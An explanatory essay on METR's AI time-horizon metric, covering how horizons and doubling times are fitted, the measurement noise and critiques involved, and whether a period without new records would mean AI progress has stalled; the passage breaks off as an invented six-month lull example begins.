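# Has AI progress stalled? What a period without measured gains says about the doubling-time trend

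## What is said to double, and what would count as a stall?

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research nonprofit, introduced the measure in March 2025 and keeps a public chart of it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) called this "the most famous chart in AI". People who say that AI capability doubles every few months are usually referring to it.

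Not every new model beats the best value so far. After a few months without a higher one, people begin to ask whether progress has stalled. The answer depends on what the chart measures and on what they mean by "stalled", which they use for several different situations.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses a set of 170 tasks, most of them from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a Python program by writing custom code for graphics processors takes eight hours. The longest tasks take about 30 hours. Each task has a scoring rule that a computer can apply.

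The researchers then timed professionals with about five years of experience on average, who did the longer tasks in the same software environment as the models and earned bonuses for finishing and for finishing fast. METR's own staff did the very short tasks. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length themselves.

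The researchers then tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2025. Each model made about eight attempts at each task using a scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands and see the results. The researchers marked every attempt as a success or a failure, and for tasks with graded scores they set the pass mark at human performance. Success rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. According to METR's blog post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which has the same title as the paper, the best models of the time had success rates of almost 100% on tasks under four minutes and below 10% on tasks over about four hours.

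To turn those success rates into one number per model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1:

p = σ(β (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Both h and β are fitted for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer.

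Suppose a model produces the following (invented) success rates.

| Human time for the task | Observed success | Curve with h = 60 minutes, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 78% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 52% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 21% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 5% | 6% |

With natural logarithms and β = 1, the formula simplifies to p = h/(h + t), which can be used to check the right-hand column. For the 15-minute tasks, it gives 60/(60 + 15), or 80%. This model has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. In general, the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

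The invented model is close to a real one. Kwa and colleagues found a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ratio between the two horizons varies between models, though. Claude Opus 4.5, a later Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes when METR first published its results, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon was a record, but the 80% horizon was about the same as for older models, so the same release could look like a leap or like no progress, depending on which success rate a reader looked at. From here on, "time horizon" means the 50% horizon unless the text names 80%.

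The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes a person. A model is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with the public chart, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people who were timed were new to each task, so METR compares "two hours" with what a new hire or a freelancer gets done in two hours, which can be much less than what someone who already knows the code would manage.

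### Why the chart has a logarithmic axis

Lee lists METR's values as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). On a linear axis with one centimetre per hour, GPT-4 would sit less than a millimetre above zero, and the whole period before o1 would look flat.

A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal ratios, so going from one minute to two takes up as much room as going from eight hours to sixteen. On such an axis, the tenfold step from GPT-4 to o1 is larger than the fourfold step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, even though the first added 36 minutes and the second added nine hours.

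If a horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every D months, then after m months it is h₀ · 2^(m/D). Its base-2 logarithm is log₂ h₀ + m/D, a straight line that rises one unit every D months. D is the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double on a fitted exponential trend. A straight line on a logarithmic chart therefore means a constant doubling time. If the line becomes less steep, the doubling time is getting longer, which can happen even while the horizon gains more hours each year than it did the year before.

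The original claim comes from Kwa and colleagues, who drew such a line through the models of 2019 to early 2025 and found a doubling about every seven months. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. The post *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR revised its tasks in January 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling in under four months.

A test scored from 0 to 100% cannot show growth of this kind, because a score of 60% cannot double. If the horizon doubles six times, from 1 hour to 64 hours, with the same five task lengths in the table and β still at 1, the average success rate goes from 50% to 59, 68, 77, 84, 90 and 94%. The gain per doubling shrinks from nine points to four, so anyone who had only the scores would report a slowdown.

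The test reaches its ceiling near the top of that sequence, at the point where a model solves so much of the test that the score no longer shows how good the model is. Test designers can raise the ceiling by spreading their questions over a wider range of difficulty, but *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that, with a fixed number of questions, this leaves fewer at each level and makes the results noisier. METR chose a very wide spread, and its first task suite, TH1, had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised that number to 31.

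### An index without a unit

The main alternative to the time horizon is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines the results of 41 benchmarks into a single score per model, and it can keep measuring progress after models reach the top of any one benchmark because the benchmarks overlap in difficulty. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1% on a set of mock competition problems. GPT-5 scored 87% on the competition problems and 25% on FrontierMath, which is much harder. GSM8K is too easy to distinguish well between today's strong models, and FrontierMath is too hard to distinguish well between weak ones, but the results of models tested on two of the sets show how the difficulty of those sets compares.

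The formula will look familiar:

performance = σ(α (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the steepness of the benchmark's curve. METR uses the same S-curve, but it bases a task's difficulty on how long people take to complete it, whereas Epoch AI estimates difficulty from the models' scores.

With that choice, nobody has to pay professionals to spend days on tasks, so the index can include far more models and subjects. But its scale has no natural unit. Adding 50 to every C and every D leaves the predicted scores exactly the same, and so does doubling them all and halving every α. The numbers on the scale are therefore a convention. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) stands at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but this doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. For the same reason, the ECI has no doubling time, and people who follow it speak of points per year.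 Since C takes the place of log h in METR's formula, a steady gain in points corresponds to a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart and doesn't mean that growth has become merely linear.

A single number also puts every skill on one scale, so it cannot reproduce opposite patterns of strengths and weaknesses. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most humans are nearly perfect on abstract visual puzzles and close to guessing on specialist science questions, while many models show the reverse.

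Lewis (2026) raises a broader objection in *General capability*. Saying that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" requires a scale on which each additional unit means the same amount of improvement, as each additional degree Celsius means the same amount of warmth. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. The objection seems right about "capability" in general, and it clearly applies to the ECI. It has less force against the narrower claim that the length of software task that models complete has doubled, because hours are a real unit and the claim is true or false whatever one thinks about capability. But that doubling would not show that the models have become twice as good at anything else.

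### Four things people call a stall

The frontier, or record, is the best measured value among all models released up to a given date, so it never falls. It moves in steps, with flat stretches between them, even when the underlying growth is smooth. A lull is one of these flat stretches, a period in which no measurement sets a new record, whatever the cause. A stall, in the strict sense, means that growth in the underlying capability has stopped or fallen far below its trend. People can see a lull on the chart, but they have to infer a stall. Everyday usage confuses the two with each other and with a couple of other things.

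"Stall" often means only that no new record has appeared, and a flat stretch can come from METR's workload. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete list of the most capable models. Running and checking an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some releases. Its page at one point listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measurement.

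Others use "stall" to mean that growth continues at a lower rate, which would still matter a great deal. A one-hour horizon that doubles every seven months reaches eight hours after 21 months, but if it doubles every 14 months, it reaches less than three hours in that time. The most prominent evidence from late 2026 suggests acceleration instead. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the pace of progress there, judged by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice that of earlier years. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). There is also a standing prediction,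 in *METR Time Horizons*, that growth will fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

A different complaint is that test scores go up while useful work does not. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued in November 2026 that AI's performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google is falling further behind an extrapolation of METR's chart. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that take humans two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Naam's case is therefore about the speed of growth and the level reached, not a standstill. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual work from Epoch AI, and none, including the two that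 lead the ECI, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The gap is striking, but it was measured at one date, so showing a stall on real work would require repeating the exercise with later models and finding no improvement.

Finally, the measurements themselves can stop. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR described even its enlarged suite, TH1.1, as nearly saturated. In March, in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), it explained that results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis; correcting one mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. In May it added a notice to the chart that values above 16 hours are unreliable. The chart could no longer reliably distinguish a true horizon of 20 hours from one of 60, so a plateau would have been no evidence of a stall, and a continued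 rise would have been poor evidence against one. METR's next suite, TH2, followed in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), TH2 adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities still improve exponentially on it, though the models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding.

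## How noisy is the measurement of a single model?

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method whose ranges contain the true value 95% of the time. Lee quotes a tweet by David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Because the trend is measured in doublings, we can express the noise in doublings too. The interval from 5 to 66 hours spans a factor of 13.2, or 3.7 doublings (log₂ 13.2 ≈ 3.7). If the errors follow a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale, a 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error (the typical size of an error) is about 0.95 of a doubling. At a doubling every four months, that equals nearly four months of progress. The conversion is rough because the interval is lopsided,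 with an upper end at 5.5 times the estimate and a lower end at the estimate divided by 2.4.

Earlier models have narrower intervals. The first five rows below use the values that METR published with TH1.1 in January 2026.

| Model | Horizon | 95% interval | Width in doublings | Standard error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.1 | 0.54 |
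| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.7 | 0.44 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 1.4 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 2.0 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 2.1 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 3.7 | 0.95 |

METR computes these intervals with a bootstrap, a method that imitates drawing a new sample by resampling the old one. METR's program randomly picks groups of similar tasks, allowing repeats, then tasks within each group and attempts within each task. It fits the curve to the resampled data and repeats this many times. The interval holds the middle 95% of the results. It accounts for chance in which tasks ended up in the suite and how the attempts went, but not for errors in the human times, a badly chosen curve or bugs.

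### A few long tasks carry a lot of weight

In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR names the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. The suite's 228 tasks range in length from one second to 30 hours, and few of them are long. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours, the value he remembered, to 8 or 20 hours.

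The tasks also fall into 79 families of similar tasks, and a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others. To limit the influence of large families, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

Eight attempts by a model at one task provide much less information than eight independent attempts would. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that if the attempts were independent, a model's attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. In METR's data, this happens in 83% of cases. METR would therefore need more tasks to narrow the intervals much.

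A few tasks can change a single model's measured horizon a lot. About 15% of METR's task suite is public, so models may have seen those tasks in training. To check whether this affected its results, METR recomputed every horizon without them. For most models, the horizon rose or fell by no more than 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Opus 4.6's high measured horizon was due almost entirely to RE-Bench, a set of five long machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one task that Opus 4.5 had always failed. On three others, the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Opus 4.6 is also good at optimisation problems generally, which are what RE-Bench consists of, so the scores look genuine. But METR would have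 reported a much lower horizon if it had chosen a different, equally reasonable set of long tasks.

The jump would also have been much smaller on the private tasks alone. Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2. If using only the private tasks changed GPT-5.2's horizon as little as it changed most others, Opus 4.6 was ahead by about a fifth on those tasks.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin suspects a larger leak. Most of METR's tasks longer than a minute come from a collection called HCAST, and Witkin checked 35 of the 46 HCAST families in TH1. Eleven had public solutions, and the tasks in another ten were public without their solutions. METR counted only 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks in TH1.1 as public, so its check may not have removed every task that Witkin suspects was leaked.

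Other critics worry about targeted training. TH1 had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which most of 2025's records fell, and METR had published the tasks' topics. A company could raise its models' horizons by training on similar problems, even without meaning to. METR's check cannot rule this out, because such training would also help with the private tasks.

### How long do the tasks take people?

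Many of the human times behind METR's curve are estimates. According to Nguyen and Fithian, experts estimated the times for 29% of the tasks in TH1.1. METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

METR worked out that about 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. For a task that takes four hours, this means 80% of estimates would fall between one and 16 hours. Under METR's noise model, averaging the times of three people who complete the task shrinks the factor of three to about 1.8.

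Some of this noise cancels out across tasks, but not among the longest ones. Tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to have times that are too long by chance, so a model that solves them gets too much credit. In one of two corrections it tried, METR treated every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

In the other method, SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), METR added more noise to the task lengths, recorded how far the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to what they would be with no noise. This cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. Leaving out the public tasks as well lowered it to 5 hours 20 minutes, close to the bottom of the original interval. METR warns against relying on these figures and could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. The correction did not substantially change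 the 50% horizon for models before Opus 4.5.

Witkin objects, more basically, that METR timed too few people and the wrong ones. For the 97 HCAST tasks in TH1, METR had 286 successful attempts, about three per task. It recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, so slower workers earned more per task.

The objection about numbers is fair, and METR's factor of three supports it. The objection about pay is weaker because there were bonuses for speed. Witkin reports that whoever finished a task fastest received a bonus of the full hourly rate times the average time for the task. At $75 an hour and an average of four hours, finishing first earned a $300 bonus, while taking an extra hour earned $75. Hourly pay would mainly have slowed down people who saw no chance of finishing first.

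METR made other choices that it could reasonably have made differently. In its January 2026 list of the method's limitations, METR says that different conventions for human times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. Top engineers would have been faster than the people it timed. Using the arithmetic mean of the successful times instead of the geometric mean would give a figure about 25% higher. METR also leaves out failed attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But someone who gives up after six hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than that.

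In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28 to 47%, whereas METR's corrections for noise lower them. ErnestScribbler also estimated that every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were, as a group, too slow or too fast by as much as one person typically differs from another.

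Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. This is reassuring because another reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, had to treat the human times as known and warned that this "could be a big deal". ErnestScribbler is a pseudonymous analyst who used AI to write nearly all the code, but the code is public, so others can check it.

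### The curve, and what easy tasks do to it

METR chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable. Under this rule, a failure on a task with predicted success rate p adds a penalty of −ln(1 − p). The penalty is 0.69 when p is 50% and 6.9, ten times as large, when p is 99.9%.

Models occasionally fail trivial tasks. A shallower curve assigns these failures a higher probability, so they make the best fit shallower, and a shallower curve tends to reach 50% at a longer task length. Failures on long tasks limit this effect for a mid-range model, but Opus 4.6 is so close to the top of the suite that it has few such failures.

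METR demonstrated the problem by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. These results were strictly better than the model's real ones, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

METR then tried eleven other ways of fitting the results. One capped predicted success at 99.5%, others used curves that allow for more failures on easy tasks, and some used no fixed formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. For Opus 4.6, the highest and lowest horizon estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%.

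METR compared methods by repeatedly leaving out one family of tasks and predicting its results from the rest. The best method was one of the simplest, a logistic curve with the same slope for all models. Nguyen and Fithian ran a similar comparison, in which the shared slope beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures. METR's figures imply that this method gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian did better still by letting difficulty rise unevenly with task length, which moved the horizons of some older models outside METR's original intervals.

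The 80% horizon is less trustworthy than the 50% horizon. METR explains that its curve has only two adjustable numbers and cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately, so a model that improves on very hard tasks can get a lower 80% horizon. Analysts disagree on the direction of the error. METR's alternative curves mostly give higher values than the published ones, whereas *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates that the published values are about ten times too high. It argues that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, and that the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it.

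### Corrections and new versions

The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 also concerned the slope. Its program had penalised steep curves. This kind of penalty, known as regularisation, is a common way to keep a statistical model from following its data too closely, but METR found that it had made all the curves slightly too shallow. Shallower curves tended to lengthen the horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones, which exaggerated the difference between them. On 3 March, METR made the penalty too small to matter, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

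The move from TH1 to TH1.1 had larger effects. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could pass without doing the work. Although the models hadn't changed, GPT-5's measured time horizon rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

METR says the new values generally lie within the old intervals. Of the seven models for which it lists both an old and a new value, only a version of GPT-4 falls outside. But the intervals are meant to cover the variation from drawing an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks, so even one miss in seven is more than one would expect. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

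At the same time, METR changed the software that runs the tests. On the same TH1 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes with the old software and 164 with the new, while GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. Chance explains part of these differences, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. METR attributes a relatively small share of the overall revision to the new software.

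### Errors that shift the line and errors that shift one point

Whether an error can imitate a stall depends on which models it affects. On the logarithmic scale,

log₂(measured horizon) = log₂(true horizon) + s + e

where s is an error that all models share and e is an error specific to one model. In a comparison between two models, s cancels out and the difference between their values of e remains.

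If METR's human times were all 2.3 times too long, every horizon would be too long by the same factor. The whole trend line would sit 1.2 doublings too high, but its slope would be correct, and the error would not create a false jump or lull. At a doubling every four months, models would reach any given horizon about five months later than the chart suggests.

Several complaints about METR's chart concern errors of this sort. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require operating a computer by sight. Witkin points out that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of METR's original tasks, which resemble real work more closely. These are serious objections to applying the "12 hours" figure to work in general. They affect the estimated growth rate only if the gap between horizons on these tasks and the horizons METR charts changes over time.

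If METR's estimate for one new model is a doubling too high, the chart shows a jump and then a lull. At a doubling every four months, later models need four months to catch up with the false record, even if METR measures them perfectly. Records are especially prone to this error, because the highest of many noisy values is more likely to be too high than too low. If an estimate is too low, a model that should have set a record doesn't, and the flat stretch lasts until the next record.

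The table converts the errors described so far into doublings.

| Source of error | Change in the measured horizon, in doublings | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing one long task | −0.9 to +0.5 | Opus 4.6 |
| Leaving out public tasks | −0.7 for Opus 4.6, about 0.1 either way for most others | Mainly Opus 4.6 |
| Using a different curve | down to −0.6 | Recent models |
| Correcting for random noise in human times | about −0.5, possibly 0 to −1.3 | Opus 4.5 and later |
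| Removing the penalty on steep curves | down to −0.3 | Recent models |
| Moving from TH1 to TH1.1 | −1.2 to +0.6 | Older models down, newer ones up |
| Counting failed human attempts | +0.4 to +0.6 | All models |
| Timing people who are all too slow or too fast | 1.2 in either direction | All models |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some errors twice. Correcting four of the first five mostly lowers the newest horizons and leaves older ones nearly unchanged, so these errors make progress look faster than it is. The move to TH1.1 raised the newer values and lowered the older ones, which suggests that the earlier values made progress look slower than it was.

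Because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, they share part of the error in the published intervals, and METR says comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest. If two models each have a standard error of 0.5 doublings and their errors have a correlation of 0.75 (an invented figure), the standard error of the difference is 0.5 × √(2 × 0.25), or 0.35 doublings. A model that beats the record by 20% is ahead by 0.26 doublings, which is still less than one standard error. METR likewise sees little sense in caring whether a model is just below the frontier or 10% or 20% above it.

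### Does the trend survive?

Nguyen and Fithian criticise METR's logistic curve in detail, but they do not challenge the exponential trend. They regard it as an empirical finding because the fit never uses the models' release dates. They disagree with some other critics, who have argued that the trend follows almost automatically from the choice of a logistic curve.

Measurement errors also have less effect on the long-run trend because it spans so many doublings. Time horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is more than 14 doublings, so an error of one doubling at either end changes the average pace by about 7%. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. METR similarly argues that because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, even errors in human times that grow with task length would have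 little effect on the long-run doubling time.

Similar trends on other benchmarks are weaker support than they seem. In a reply at Transformer, which published Witkin's essay, a commenter who is apparently Witkin objects that those benchmarks have the same flaws, since annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are just as unrealistic, and AI companies train their models for all of the benchmarks. Agreement between benchmarks doesn't rule out an error they share. But a shared flaw would produce a false trend only if it grew with each generation of models. Heavier training on test-like tasks could have that effect, while a badly chosen group of human testers would not.

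The protection is much weaker over short periods. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler names another possible bias, which nobody outside METR can test without more data. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, the measured times would be too short for the long tasks in particular, and the chart would understate growth. There is hardly any protection when comparing one model with the next. Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.2 by one doubling, which is about as large as the standard error of the Opus 4.6 estimate alone.

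## How is a doubling time fitted, and what does a lull do to it?

METR plots each model's horizon against the date on which its developer announced the model, then draws the straight line that best fits the points. With the horizon h on a base-2 logarithmic scale, the line is

log₂ h = a + b · date

The slope b is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/b. Kwa and colleagues find the line by ordinary least squares, which makes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line as small as possible. This gives

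b = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ (x − x̄)²

where x is a model's date, y is log₂ of its horizon, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two.

### A fit small enough to do by hand

The table uses five of the horizons that METR published with TH1.1. The dates come from *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026), which reanalyses METR's results.

| Model | Date | Days since GPT-4 | Horizon in minutes | log₂ of the horizon |
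|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 713 | 60 | 5.91 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 764 | 121 | 6.92 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 877 | 214 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 986 | 320 | 8.32 |

The formula gives a slope of 0.0066 doublings per day, or one doubling every 151 days. Fitting only the four models other than GPT-4 gives a doubling time of 120 days.

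GPT-4 affects the slope this much because of its date. It came out 668 days before the average date of the five models, and no other model is more than 318 days from that average. The slope formula squares these distances, so GPT-4 contributes 74% of the denominator. In any such fit, the oldest and newest models have the most influence on the slope, and a lull always involves the newest ones.

Comparing just two models at a time shows the same sensitivity. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon doubled 4.1 times in 713 days, or once every 174 days. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled 2.4 times in 273 days, or once every 113 days. The size of this apparent acceleration depends on the measurement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is used in both figures. If that model's true horizon were one standard error higher, at 81 minutes instead of 60, the two doubling times would be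 157 and 138 days, and most of the acceleration would disappear. If it were one standard error lower, at 44 minutes, they would be 195 and 96 days.

### Why published figures range from three months to seven

Most published doubling times come from METR's measurements and differ mainly in which years they cover. The table also includes figures from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), an essay written two weeks after GPT-5 came out.

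| Source | Release dates covered | Task suite | Doubling time in days | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | TH1 | 212 | 171 to 249 |
| Kwa and colleagues | 2024 only | TH1 | 104 | none given |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | TH1 | 196 | 162 to 223 |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | TH1.1, with TH1 values before 2023 | 196 | none given |
| METR, January 2026 | 2023 to 2025 | TH1 | 165 | 129 to 211 |
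| METR, January 2026 | 2023 to 2025 | TH1.1 | 131 | 107 to 161 |
| METR, January 2026 | 2024 to 2025 | TH1 | 109 | none given |
| METR, January 2026 | 2024 to 2025 | TH1.1 | 89 | none given |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2024 | METR's tasks | about 185 | none given |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2025, to August | METR's tasks | about 135 | none given |
| Gulyas | March 2023 to December 2025 | METR's tasks | 121 or 130 | none given |

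A doubling every 212 days multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year. A doubling every 89 days multiplies it by 17.

The start date makes the largest difference. On TH1.1, moving it from 2019 to 2023 shortens the doubling time from 196 days to 131, and moving it to 2024 shortens the doubling time to 89 days. This may be because a window that opens in 2023 includes a nearly flat year, while one that opens in 2024 begins just before the steepest climb in the data. In Gulyas's estimates for individual models, the record time horizon rose only from 3.1 minutes in March 2023 to 3.7 minutes in April 2024, then doubled about 3.7 times in 156 days to reach 46.5 minutes by September 2024.

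That climb may also have been easier than it looks. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's tasks is for AI models and compared this with how long the task takes people. Difficulty hardly increases between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily again. They conclude that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold steps. Most of the 2024 climb was in this easier range, so the 89-day doubling time is a poor guide to the pace at horizons of many hours. The four 2025 models in the first table, all at an hour or more, gave a doubling time of 120 days.

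For 2024 alone, the table gives two very different doubling times, 104 and 185 days. One likely reason is that a fit restricted to models released in 2024 leaves out the record that stood when the year began. On TH1, that record was 8.5 minutes, set by the November 2023 version of GPT-4. In December 2024, o1 reached 39 minutes, which is 2.2 doublings in 395 days, or one every 180 days. The restricted fit starts lower because early 2024 models such as Claude 3 Opus were weaker than that GPT-4, so some of the growth it measures is new models catching up with the old record.

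The change of task suite matters less. Switching from TH1 to TH1.1 shortened the doubling time by about a fifth, both since 2023 and since 2024. When pairs of models are compared, almost all of the difference comes from GPT-4. The doubling time from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 211 days on TH1 and 174 on TH1.1, while from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 it is 115 days on TH1 and 113 on TH1.1. Both suites give 196 days for the whole period, but this is weak evidence that the suite doesn't matter, because METR had to reuse the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which strongly influence the slope.

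Using a task suite from another source can change the doubling time more. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with repair times estimated by annotators, the horizon doubled about every 70 days. They found the annotators had underestimated repair times, especially for the easiest tasks. This makes weak models' horizons look shorter than they are, which steepens the trend line.

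The success threshold has the smallest effect on the doubling time. From 2019 to early 2025, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212. Gulyas got 121 days for both with METR's logistic curve. With a more flexible curve, which assumes only that success never rises with task length, the doubling times were 130 days at 50% and 111 days at 80%.

All of the January doubling times are also slightly too short, because they predate METR's correction of March 2026, which lowered recent horizons more than older ones. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5 by the maximum of 20% and left the older models unchanged, the doubling time would rise from 151 to 159 days measured from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, and from 113 to 130 days measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5. The second increase is about three times as large in percentage terms, because the same error is spread over nine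 months instead of 32.

The confidence intervals reflect only random variation in the tasks and attempts, so they do not cover this disagreement about dates. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023, measured on TH1.1, ends at 161 days, and its interval for the doubling time since 2019, measured on TH1, begins at 162. Both estimates can be right because they average over different years.

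The best-supported doubling time for 2025 is about four months. Fits to four or five models are crude, but Gulyas's fit to 18 models and ryan_greenblatt's estimate for 2025 give similar figures, and *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* also gives about four months for METR's straight-line fit. These estimates share most of their data, so their agreement shows only that the result holds across different methods. The trajectories analysis also found other curves that fit equally well, which matters more for extrapolation than for the average pace so far.

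### Six flat months in an invented series

Suppose one new model comes out every month and METR can measure each one perfectly. The horizon doubles every four months from month 0 to month 24. For the next six months, each new model only equals the record. After month 30, growth resumes at the old rate.

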